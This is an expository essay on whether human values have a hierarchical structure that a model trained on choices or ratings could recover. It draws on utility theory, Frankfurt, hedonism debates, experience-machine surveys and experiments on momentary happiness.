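# Whether human values form a hierarchy that a learned model could recover

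## What it means to say that human values have a hierarchy

Human values are the things people care about and that more or less guide their choices, such as comfort, friendship, music, fairness and a life with direction. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all described these values as a hierarchy, in which some rank above others or contain them. Some values belong to a single experience, such as the taste of a peach, while others depend on how experiences relate. For example, whether a piece of music is new depends on whether the listener has heard it before, and whether a career is improving depends on how its earlier years went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things good in themselves, which includes "pleasures and satisfactions" as well as "adventure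 and novelty" and "harmony and proportion in one's own life".

How much of what people value is of this relational kind? Could a model trained on people's choices, words or brain activity recover how their values fit together? The answers matter in practice because engineers already train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. A model might predict all those judgements correctly but misrepresent people's reasons for them.

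### Preferences, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person or group rates one thing above another. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The name is misleading because economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, which they thought explained preferences. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately. Economists then started from preferences instead and used the numbers only to record them.

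The course notes *Utility* give the example of someone who prefers bananas to oranges and oranges to apples. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would represent these preferences, and so would 300, 2 and 1, because both sets put the fruit in the same order. Neither set shows how much better a banana is, or why. Scoring preferences this way requires them to be complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that whoever ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C also ranks A at least as high as C.

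Preferences among gambles give some information about how far apart the options are. Suppose the fruit lover is indifferent between getting an orange for sure and a coin toss for a banana or an apple. A method devised by Frank Ramsey and refined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then places the orange halfway between the other two. As on a thermometer, differences between values on the resulting scale are meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary. The scale is still a record of preferences, which now include preferences among gambles.

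In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn by trial and error, reward is the immediate signal an agent learns from. It is distinct from value, which is the total reward the agent expects from a situation onwards. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, says a state has high value if one can reliably move from it to states with high reward. Standing in a ticket queue, for example, has little reward but may have a good deal of value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that AI researchers also use "reward" more loosely, for what is desirable in itself, for a biological learning signal and for how useful something is as a means to something else.

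A learned model is a program with internal numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of data. It is usually a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score outputs as people would. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward an agent pursues from the agent's actions. Both methods need an assumption about how utility leads to choice, usually that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Choice is random at β = 0 and becomes more predictable as β grows, until the person almost always picks the best option. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by one unit, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person picks it.

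### Five things that "hierarchy" can mean

Suppose Ruth meets an old friend to hear a string quartet play a piece they both know well and then a premiere.

Ruth paid for a ticket and stood on a crowded tram to see a friend. She valued the ticket and the ride only for where they led, so they had instrumental value, while whatever she valued for itself had terminal value. Philosophers find the end of such a chain by repeatedly asking why something is good, until the only answer left is that it just is. Their term "intrinsic value" refers to what is good for its own sake, whereas terminal value refers to what Ruth cares about for its own sake, and she could be mistaken about what is good. Where the chain ends also depends on the problem. *Value Focused Thinking*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of a book by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, gives the example of a regulator dealing with carbon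 monoxide. The regulator may aim to reduce emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure, or damage to health, and each of these aims is a means to the next. Similarly, Ruth may value her friend's company for itself or because it keeps her from feeling lonely, and her trip would look the same in either case.

A value can also be part of a larger value. Ruth might judge the evening by its music, company and comfort, and the music by the playing and the choice of pieces. The playing is part of the music, and it would be odd to call it a means to the music. People confuse parts with means because asking why something matters brings out both relations. In Keeney's road safety example, reducing child casualties matters because reducing human casualties matters, and this "because" links a part to its whole.

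Decision analysts draw such groupings as trees and multiply weights down the branches, a procedure described by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*. If music carries half the total weight and playing carries 60 per cent of music, playing carries 30 per cent overall. They also report that when an analyst splits one objective into several, people may give it more weight in total, although the information is the same. So Ruth might appear to care more about comfort once somebody has divided it into seats, heating and trams. A grouping has to constrain Ruth's preferences to be a fact about her and not just about the drawing. The usual constraint is separability, which means that her trade-offs within the group do not depend on anything outside it. Music is a separable group if, for example, she would give up the same amount of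 good playing for a more interesting programme whoever sat beside her.

A third meaning is priority, where some values matter little until more urgent ones are met. If the concert hall were on fire, the quality of the second violin would not matter. The best-known hierarchy in psychology, from Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), is of this kind. Maslow argued that hungry people are driven mainly by hunger until they have plenty of bread, and that successively "higher" needs then take over. He called this a "hierarchy of relative prepotency". Ed Diener, a psychologist who tested the theory on survey data from around the world, found it largely correct in that meeting these needs was associated with happiness everywhere. But he told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people can report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs are not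 fully met. This is evidence against the view that people must fulfil their needs in a strict order, but weaker evidence about which needs they would sacrifice for others, since a hungry person may have good friends and still choose bread over company.

In its strictest form, priority is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, so any gain in safety, however slight, outweighs any gain in music. Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such a preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. The problem arises when both goods vary continuously, because each level of safety then needs its own stretch of the number line to hold all the better and worse music at that level, and the line doesn't have room for that many separate stretches. With a finite list of evenings, a large enough weight on safety always produces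 the right order. Anyone who watches a finite number of Ruth's choices may therefore be unable to tell an absolute priority from a trade-off that very heavily favors safety.

Some features of an experience depend on simpler features. Ruth hears a melody in the notes, expects the phrase to close a certain way, and is surprised when the premiere breaks off early. Surprise is a higher-order transformation of experience, meaning a quantity computed from several experiences or features of experience. Novelty is another, because it depends on how the piece compares with everything she has heard before. So is improvement, which depends on how the quartet's playing compares with last year's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that a reader can judge a research paper's novelty only against a whole field of existing work.

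Sotala thinks human concepts in general have this layered form, with higher concepts defined at least partly through lower ones, and he sees a resemblance to neural networks. His example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In its internal map of *Space Invaders*, screens that looked different but had similar expected future reward lay close together. The program had learned, at least in a primitive way, to abstract from how a screen looked to how much it was worth. It is a much larger step to claim that the worth of a screen resembles anything Ruth cares about.

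Layered features strain the standard formula for reward, in which the utility of a whole sequence is the sum of the rewards at each moment:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the state of the world at a given moment and a is the action taken in it. Suppose the familiar piece gives Ruth 6 and the premiere 8. The sum is 14 in either order, so it cannot express a wish for the evening to build towards the premiere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give keeping a promise and narrative coherence as examples of the same limit. The limit can be avoided by including in each state a record of everything relevant that came before. The formula is then a plain sum again, but all the structure is now in the description of the state, where someone inspecting only the formula would miss it.

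Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences. During the slow movement Ruth feels an urge to look at her phone, and she wishes she did not feel it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such attitudes central to what a person is. Course notes from Pomona College on his 1971 paper define a second-order desire as a desire to have some desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire that a certain first-order desire actually move one to act. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. An unwilling addict has a volition to resist his craving but acts on the craving anyway. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but does not care which of them he acts on. The notes also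 include a good objection to the theory, which is that it is unclear why anyone should stop at the second order. Ruth could have a third-order desire, such as a wish that her urge to look at her phone bothered her less.

A person's values could have one of these structures and lack the others. A strict hedonist has long chains of means but only one end, so he has no other end to rank against it. Frankfurt's wanton can reason well about means without having any preferences about his own desires. Someone else might have a dozen ends with no priorities among them, each of which takes an elaborate computation to detect. Evidence that values form a hierarchy in one sense is therefore not evidence that they do in another. Even if Maslow's order of needs were exactly right, we still wouldn't know whether people value novelty for itself. Similarly, a brain recording could show how surprise arises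 from expectation without showing whether anybody wants surprise.

### Whether people have a utility function at all

This account may seem to assume more order than people's values have. Beyond basic drives such as those for food and water, people do not seem to pursue anything very hard. They often do not know what they want from life, their values conflict and shift with the situation, and they act against principles they sincerely profess. A conversation, a book or a new circle of friends can change what they care about. Most ethical traditions are also not about maximizing good consequences. Some critics conclude that, even allowing for occasional irrationality, human brains do not work by maximizing a utility function. One proposed alternative is that values are mainly concepts people learn through language.

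Some of these observations are harder to reconcile with a utility function than others. Half-hearted pursuit is compatible with a utility function and a low β. When people act against their principles, their utility function may simply match what they do rather than what they say. Changes of heart rule out a single function for a whole lifetime, but a person could still have a different one for each period. A rule such as keeping promises can be included in a function that ranks whole histories instead of final outcomes. Not knowing what one wants is a more serious problem because it suggests that preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, and the experiments they cite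 found that real preferences can be incomplete in this way.

The most serious problem for a fixed ranking of values is that choices can depend on the situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest, Erna, goes without dessert rather than take the last apple in the bowl. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. No fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" yields both choices. A defender can reply that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several fruits, so a utility function can still represent her choices. But the description of an outcome then has to include the other options available, and if this is always allowed, almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

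Sotala grants that people violate the axioms of utility theory but thinks this is far from the worst problem. He objects that the standard definition makes preferences "atomic units with no internal structure". He describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats even though they understand the rule. A model based only on their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

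He also gives a legal example. American law once gave landowners control of all the space above their land, until aeroplanes made that unworkable and Congress and the Supreme Court treated the air as a public highway. We can see that landowners lose little from this change only if we know why they wanted the space, and a bare preference for unlimited ownership does not include the reason. The complaint is fair, but it is about how much information a utility function includes. A modeller can still write the function in parts, with component values and a rule for combining them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, goes further in the same direction and argues that values have a generative rational structure which simple utility functions obscure.

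A contrary view holds that something stable does underlie human values. One version starts from shard theory, an account of human motivation from the AI alignment community, which says that a growing brain acquires a model of the world and, attached to it, many learned impulses that led to reward in the past. These impulses are contradictory and changeable. But people can also plan, and on this view their planning has one constant aim, to satisfy the weighted sum of all the impulses. Someone who loses her religion and someone who finds one would then have the same aim, but different impulses or weights. This is speculative, and "satisfy whatever impulses you have" can hold for every human being because it has almost no content. Everything that distinguishes Ruth from her friend is in the impulses and their weights, which are the parts that change.

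The weights may not exist before the choice. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that how the question is asked influences the result. Robert Nozick had a similar view of deliberation. "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights", he wrote, and deciding is partly assigning them. If he is right, a model could recover which considerations Ruth brings to a decision without finding fixed weights for them.

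Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are "at best, *approximate*" representations of human preferences. Values can still have a hierarchy in several senses if this is right. A tram ride can be a means to a concert even if Ruth cannot rank all her possible evenings, and she can wish her urges away without assigning numbers to anything. Separability and priority are properties of preferences, so one can look for them in whatever part of her ranking is firm. Precise weights become doubtful, as does any claim that one formula covers her whole life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a looser three-stage model, which still has levels but no complete utility function on top. Separate procedures first evaluate the options, each by its own concept, such as beauty or helpfulness. The second stage combines these evaluations where possible and leaves gaps elsewhere, and the third produces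 a decision.

### Prediction and recovery

Suppose now that Ruth rates every concert she attends, and that her ratings turn out to follow a simple rule:

rating = pleasure tonight + (pleasure tonight − pleasure last time)

Here she values the pleasure of the evening and, separately, improvement on the previous one. If tonight gave her 4 and last time gave her 3, the rating is 4 + 1 = 5. Another researcher proposes a different rule:

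rating = 2 × pleasure tonight − pleasure last time

On this account, she does not value improvement. Tonight's pleasure counts double, and a good previous concert makes her a little harder to please, so the rating is 8 − 3 = 5. The two rules agree for every pair of concerts because they are the same expression with the brackets in different places. Either would predict her ratings perfectly, so no number of further ratings would help anyone choose between them.

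Prediction means getting a person's preferences right, and recovery means also getting the structure that produces them right. A structure is identifiable from a given kind of data if, with unlimited data of that kind, only one structure would fit, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling. Ruth's concern with improvement is not identifiable from her ratings, but another kind of evidence might settle the question. If she forgot the previous concert entirely, the first rule would lose its comparison and give a rating of 4, while the second would lose only its penalty and give 8.

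Sometimes the ambiguity is milder. Suppose Ruth scores music and company separately, and the two scores have been equal every evening so far. Her overall rating could be their average or the lower of the two. These aggregators, or rules for combining component values into one, have given the same results only by chance. An evening with music at 9 and company at 1 would separate them, since the average is 5 and the minimum is 1. More varied data solves this problem but doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the brackets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a cruder case, in which someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that favours apples explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to any other. The second function fits the purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting the next trip to the shop.

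How much the difference matters depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute about this. Many economists hold that preferences are only patterns in actual or possible choices. On that view, the two concert rules would be the same preference written in two ways, and there would be nothing further to recover. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind that help cause choices, together with beliefs about what each option will bring. If so, it may be that only one of the rules describes what goes on in Ruth's head. Functionalists take a position in between. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, and that we should believe in the states our best explanations of behaviour require. By that standard, Ruth's ratings alone give no reason to believe that she values improvement, but her rating on the night she forgot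 the last concert could.

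## Arguments and surveys on how much of value lies beyond single experiences

Whether Ruth values improvement for its own sake is one case of an old dispute about what makes a life good. The simplest theory is that a life is as good as the total pleasure in its moments minus the pain. Critics usually imagine two evenings, lives or futures with the same total and ask whether one is still better.

### The case against adding up pleasant moments

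In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2003) explains that one such "organic whole" consists of a beautiful thing and someone's proper appreciation of it. A quartet's beautiful playing to an empty hall may have little value, and so may a listener's rapture at a bad performance she mistakes for a good one. If the playing alone is worth 1 and the rapture alone is worth 2, the two together might be worth 10, and the extra 7 belongs to neither part.

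The philosopher David Velleman made a similar argument about time. Suppose one life begins in misery and ends in contentment, and another has the same years in reverse. Both contain the same total well-being, but most people would choose the life that gets better. Velleman thought the order was only part of the reason, because how events affect one another also matters. A couple who work through ten bad years and end up happily married have gained something from those years, whereas someone who divorces after ten bad years and happily remarries has mostly left them behind, even if the two stories contain the same pleasure year by year.

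The best-known case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, which would stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that it seemed to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that we want to do things and not just feel that we are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

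People who worry about the long-term effects of AI also imagine a powerful AI system that has every human value except boredom, our dislike of repetition. Any agent that learns from experience has to divide its time between exploring to find good options and exploiting the best one it knows. An agent that only maximizes total value explores until further search is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. This system might therefore find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. No single moment would have anything wrong with it, but the people who make this argument think such a future would be almost worthless.

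Unlike the other cases, Nozick's experience machine takes away contact with the world but can supply any amount of novelty, surprise and improvement. Someone who refuses to plug in values something besides experience. But neither refusing nor accepting shows how much a person cares about the way her experiences relate to each other.

### How hedonists explain these judgements

Crisp defines hedonism as the view that pleasurable experience is the only thing good for anyone, and that it is good because it is pleasurable. Good food, a brisk walk and music share no sensation, so he suggests that an experience is a pleasure if the person having it wants it for how it feels. Someone may enjoy a whiff of perfume partly because it will not last. A hedonist can therefore accept that Ruth enjoys new music more than old, by treating novelty as a cause of pleasure and the pleasure as what is good.

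The replayed moment is harder for a hedonist, because by stipulation it never loses its charm. Crisp discusses a similar case, in which a soul in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but can live for as long as the soul likes. If pleasures add up, a long enough oyster life is better. Crisp replies that quality counts as well as quantity. A reader might enjoy the wit and syntax of *Pride and Prejudice* so much that no amount of cold lemonade could make up for losing it. This reply keeps pleasure as the only good but gives up simple addition. Crisp accepts that the oyster's life would be better if an angel could make the soul desire oyster pleasures strongly enough.

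Crisp discusses the experience machine by comparing P, who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, with Q, who has been in a machine since birth and has exactly P's experiences. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp concedes that most of us will recoil from this. But he thinks hedonists can explain the reaction. The things on Nozick's list are usually enjoyable, and people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, so treating accomplishment as an end is a good way to have a pleasant life. He adds that hunter-gatherers probably rewarded successful members of the group with food and status, which could have taught people to prize accomplishment. Pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but he thinks its value depends less on what other people admire. Rawlette (2010) similarly argues that our intuitions against hedonism are far from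 straightforward evidence that it is false.

These replies may successfully defend hedonism as a theory of what is good for people, but they are much weaker support for the claim that people value only pleasure. Crisp does not make that claim, and his hedonism is compatible with people pursuing other goals. If evolution and upbringing have made Ruth care about real friends for their own sake, then real friends are among her terminal values, whether or not she is mistaken to care about them in that way.

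Crisp also imagines R, who has P's achievements and virtues but enjoys none of them, and he doubts that her life has any value for her. Many people will agree, but this shows only that enjoyment is necessary. If the value of a life were its enjoyment multiplied by its achievement, R's life would be worth nothing, but achievement would still matter in lives that contain enjoyment. Crisp asks Moore's followers why appreciation cannot add value alone if it can add value alongside enjoyment. The same formula answers this, because multiplying appreciation by zero enjoyment gives zero.

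### Surveys about the experience machine

Later philosophers surveyed people about Nozick's experience machine, whereas Nozick had only predicted their answers. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality to life in the machine.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that such answers come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. He told students to imagine that they were already living in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay when the alternative was a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it was life as a millionaire in Monaco. In another version, 59 per cent stayed when the description stressed that life outside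 was nothing like the one they knew, but didn't indicate whether it was good. If people prized reality above all else, far more should have left for Monaco. But each group had only about 24 students, so the Monaco figure could easily be off by 20 points.

Status quo bias now favours the machine, which is also a problem. Wanting to keep one's present life is not obviously irrational either. *Experience machine experiments* reports the philosopher Basil Smith's argument that people may sensibly want to keep the relationships they have.

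Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether. He asked about 80 students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was more familiar. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. The machine was recommended by 54.5 per cent, compared with 16 per cent who had accepted it in Nozick's version. *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), a set of Weijers's conference slides, attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point rise to cutting irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making neither life the familiar one. By this reckoning, status quo bias explains less than a third of the difference.

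Rowland noticed that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could recommend it and still think reality was worth something. Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally long and happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them, or 90 per cent, chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A convinced hedonist should have no preference between the two lives, and the survey did not offer that answer. But only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most of the explanations were that reality mattered in itself.

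These results fit together if people add something like a bonus for reality:

worth of a life = pleasure + w × contact with reality

Here contact with reality is 1 outside the machine and 0 inside it, and w is the weight a person gives it. When the two lives are equally pleasant, anyone whose w is even slightly above zero will choose reality. When the machine offers more pleasure, everyone whose w is smaller than the difference in pleasure will choose the machine. So Rowland's survey suggests that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, and Weijers's suggests that about half give it less weight than a large gain in pleasure. Neither survey can determine the numerical value of w.

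People may also value reality partly because it includes other people. In his 2019 slides, Weijers reports offering 140 Americans a far more enjoyable life in a machine, and 42 per cent accepted. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent accepted. Evidently, many people wanted reality for the company. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) goes further and argues that biases explain the attachment to reality. He points to users of the virtual world Second Life, who find meaning in simulated experiences. However, unlike Weijers's machine, Second Life lets users interact with real people, who control many of its characters.

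None of this is strong evidence about higher-order value. Weijers described life in the machine as "vastly more enjoyable and varied" and as an unpredictable rollercoaster ride, so people may have chosen it partly for the novelty. A better test would offer a choice between one perfect afternoon, repeated for life with no memory of the repetition, and a varied life with equally pleasant moments. Anyone who chose the varied life would be giving weight to how experiences relate to each other.

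### How people rate whole lives

Psychologists have come closer to this test by asking people to rate entire lives. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, ran three studies in which participants read brief life stories. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable with some moderately bad years added than if it ended at its worst. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist and labour camp survivor.

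Neither judgement is compatible with adding up the years, because extra pleasure cannot lower a total and extra suffering cannot raise one. But a plain average would give the same pattern, so these judgements don't show that people were considering the shape of the life. Suppose the wonderful life has 30 years at 9, followed by five at 6. The extra years raise the total from 270 to 300 but lower the average from 9 to about 8.6. Adding five years at −5 after 30 years at −9 makes the total worse and the average better. An average also ignores how long a life lasts, and Diener and colleagues found that their participants largely ignored it too. They also report that people gave heavy weight to the end of a life. The clearest way to distinguish that weighting from averaging is to show people the same years in a different order.

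People who rate a stranger's life from a short story may be judging it as a story, in which a slow decline makes a weak ending. They might choose differently if the mildly pleasant years were their own. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009) points out that most studies of endings varied how pleasant the last events were, but not how meaningful. It found that events after a person's death also change how people rate the life, much as endings do. Such events cannot change anything the dead person felt, so these raters were counting something other than experience.

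### How much is lost with one missing value

The replayed moment is one case in a broader argument that value is fragile, meaning that a future could have nearly everything people care about and still be worthless because it lacks one thing. The missing thing could be boredom, or consciousness, as in a system that makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. It could also be the real activity behind a feeling, as in a mind that enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend but never discovers, loves or helps anyone. Proponents claim that several omissions would each make a future worthless, but not that every omission would.

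Some people don't share this intuition and think that a universe full of beings who relive one perfect moment would be much better than an empty one. Others question whether an AI system could easily lack boredom. One could put the taste of fat on a list of things people like and give it a score, but boredom depends on how repetitive recent experience has been or how much a person is still learning. Someone who misses summer in winter and winter in summer has no fixed score for either season. On this view, boredom is part of how the whole agent works. Programs that write text one word at a time can get stuck repeating themselves, because each repetition makes another more likely, and they need some way to break the loop. Human boredom might break similar loops over minutes, months and years, in which case any capable agent would need a version of it.

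On the same view, most human values come from a small innate set. People are born with responses to things like warmth, food and repetition, and they learn to value whatever has led to these rewards. Even the wish for children might be mostly learned. Sexual desire and attachment to a newborn seem innate, but people may have come to want descendants because children were useful as workers and defenders, which would fit with birth rates falling as children became an expense. This is a guess, and birth rates could have fallen for many other reasons. If it is right, higher-order values could be a tiny part of the innate list and still affect nearly everything people do, so their share of the list would be a poor measure of how much they matter.

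Defenders of fragility can answer that an agent needs a loop breaker to escape unproductive loops, but has no need to tire of a loop that gives it exactly what it wants. People do tire of good things, and they would not want to lose this trait merely because a more efficient agent could do without it.

A dispute about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose utility function had about 8,000 parts, raises the same issue. Someone who lost all the parts could build an equally good player from the single aim of winning, and perhaps human values are also details that one could reconstruct from a simpler aim. The reply is that Deep Blue's programmers cared about winning and not about the parts, whereas humans care about the parts themselves. A more efficient way of spreading human genes would not console anyone for the loss of music and friendship.

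Some people have put numbers on this disagreement by estimating how much value would be lost if AI replaced humanity. One rough estimate, chosen for the sake of argument, is that successors with a human-like temperament, trained on human culture and still curious, would create a future with 70 per cent of the value it could have had with humans in it. A critic thinks this figure is at least ten times too high, because human values often behave like a minimum, where the worst component sets the overall result. For example, a future without happiness might contain diverse, complex and interesting beings who are always miserable.

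The person who made the estimate also guessed how likely such successors are to have each of six important properties: 80 per cent for consciousness, 90 per cent for there being more than one mind, 99 per cent for caring about each other, 90 per cent for getting bored, 80 per cent for not simply hacking their own rewards, and 90 per cent for continuing to learn. Multiplying these gives a 46 per cent chance that all six are present, and multiplying the chances of failure gives a 4 in 10 million chance that all six are absent. Someone who thinks that value is fragile would worry about the 54 per cent chance that at least one is missing, rather than about total failure or the average outcome. These calculations treat the properties as independent, which they surely are not, since minds cannot care about each other if there is only one of them. But correcting that would not close the gap between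 54 per cent and almost zero, which comes from different views about how values combine.

### Why the answer depends on the aggregator

Suppose a future has six component values, each scored from 0 to 1. Comfort, friendship, knowledge, freedom and beauty all score 0.9, but novelty scores only 0.05. The mean is 4.55 ÷ 6, or about 0.76. The geometric mean is the sixth root of the scores' product, (0.9⁵ × 0.05)^(1/6), or about 0.56. The minimum is 0.05.

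| Aggregator | All six at 0.9 | Novelty falls to 0.05 | Comfort falls to 0.05 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mean is close to the optimistic estimate of 70 per cent, and the minimum is less than a tenth of that estimate. Two people could agree on every fact about this future and on all six scores and still disagree this much about its value.

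How much of human value is higher-order depends on how its components are aggregated. If novelty alone collapses, the future loses 16 per cent of its value by the mean, 38 per cent by the geometric mean and 94 per cent by the minimum. By the minimum, however, the future would also lose 94 per cent if comfort or any other component collapsed alone, so the six "shares" add up to more than 500 per cent. Once novelty has collapsed, losing comfort as well does not reduce the minimum further. Shares that add up to a whole make sense when components contribute separately, as they do in a sum or a mean.

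Choosing the mean would still leave the weights of the components to be decided. If novelty counted for half the total and the other five shared the rest, the result would be 0.48 instead of 0.76. The zero point must also be chosen. It is arbitrary on a utility scale built from gambles, so "70 per cent of the possible value" means nothing until zero value is defined. If zero is an empty universe, the obvious choice, then a future full of misery scores below zero, and a geometric mean cannot sensibly handle negative scores.

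People may also combine values differently at different levels. The surveys about Boris fit a sum of pleasure and contact with reality. The ratings of whole lives fit an average over the years better than a sum, perhaps with extra weight on the end. The case of a life without enjoyment suggests a product or a minimum, at least for enjoyment. A person could use all these rules at once, by averaging over years, adding up most of the goods within a year, and counting the whole life as worthless if it contains no enjoyment.

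## Experiments in which enjoyment depends on expectation, surprise and learning

The people in those surveys judged lives they had only read or heard about. Other researchers have studied how experiences affect one another as people have them. They had volunteers gamble, listen to pop songs or teach themselves a puzzle, then asked how they felt or watched what they chose next.

### Happiness in a gambling game

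Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not grow with it. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance. The following formula tracked their ups and downs much better than their earnings did:

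happiness after trial t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the latest one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the player took it. EV is the expected value of a gamble the player chose, the average of its two outcomes. RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual outcome minus that average. The weights w₁ to w₃ give the strength of each influence, w₀ is the player's baseline mood, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older trials count for less.

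In Belgium, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment with 50 people. For stakes in euros and happiness on a scale from 0 to 1, their average estimates were w₀ = 0.60, w₁ = 0.14, w₂ = 0.06, w₃ = 0.15 and γ = 0.81. Suppose a player takes a certain €0.50, then wins €1 on a gamble between €1 and nothing, and then gets nothing from an identical gamble. The formula gives:

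Trial 1: 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.67

Trial 2: 0.60 + 0.81 × 0.07 + 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.76

Trial 3: 0.60 + 0.81 × 0.162 + 0.06 × 0.50 − 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.69

The terms with 0.81 carry over what the earlier trials added to the baseline. If only the third gamble changes, so that the player could either get nothing or lose €1, its expected value is −€0.50. Getting nothing beats that by €0.50, and happiness comes to 0.78 instead of 0.69. The player receives nothing in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from what else could have happened.

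The formula explained on average 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings in the original experiment and 54 per cent in the Belgian one. Rutledge and colleagues also released a shorter version of the game on smartphones, which 18,420 unpaid people played. They divided the players into 92 groups of 200, and in every group guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors all raised happiness. All these results come from fitting the formula to ratings the researchers already had. When they used weights from the first experiment to predict other people's ratings, the formula explained less of the variation for a typical person, though still more than 23 per cent.

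Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared nine formulas on the same ratings. One that used only the latest trial explained 21 per cent of the variation, one that gave less weight to older winnings and ignored expectations explained 43 per cent, and the original formula explained 50 per cent. Expectation therefore added about seven percentage points to what recent winnings explained alone. This may understate its importance, because a large win in a gamble is usually also a pleasant surprise, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The best formula also varied considerably between people. The original was best for only 26 per cent of them, and winnings without expectations were best for 20 per cent. The original formula had beaten its rivals in the 2014 study, but that result did not replicate.

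The most recent large test is *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which added a term for mood drifting over the session. Its formula explained 64 to 69 per cent of the variation in mood in three samples from the general population and 47 per cent in patients with mood disorders. In the general samples, people with more depression-specific traits reacted less to prediction errors, and people with more anxiety-specific traits reacted more. The correlations were small, but they suggest that the same formula can describe different people if its weights are allowed to vary.

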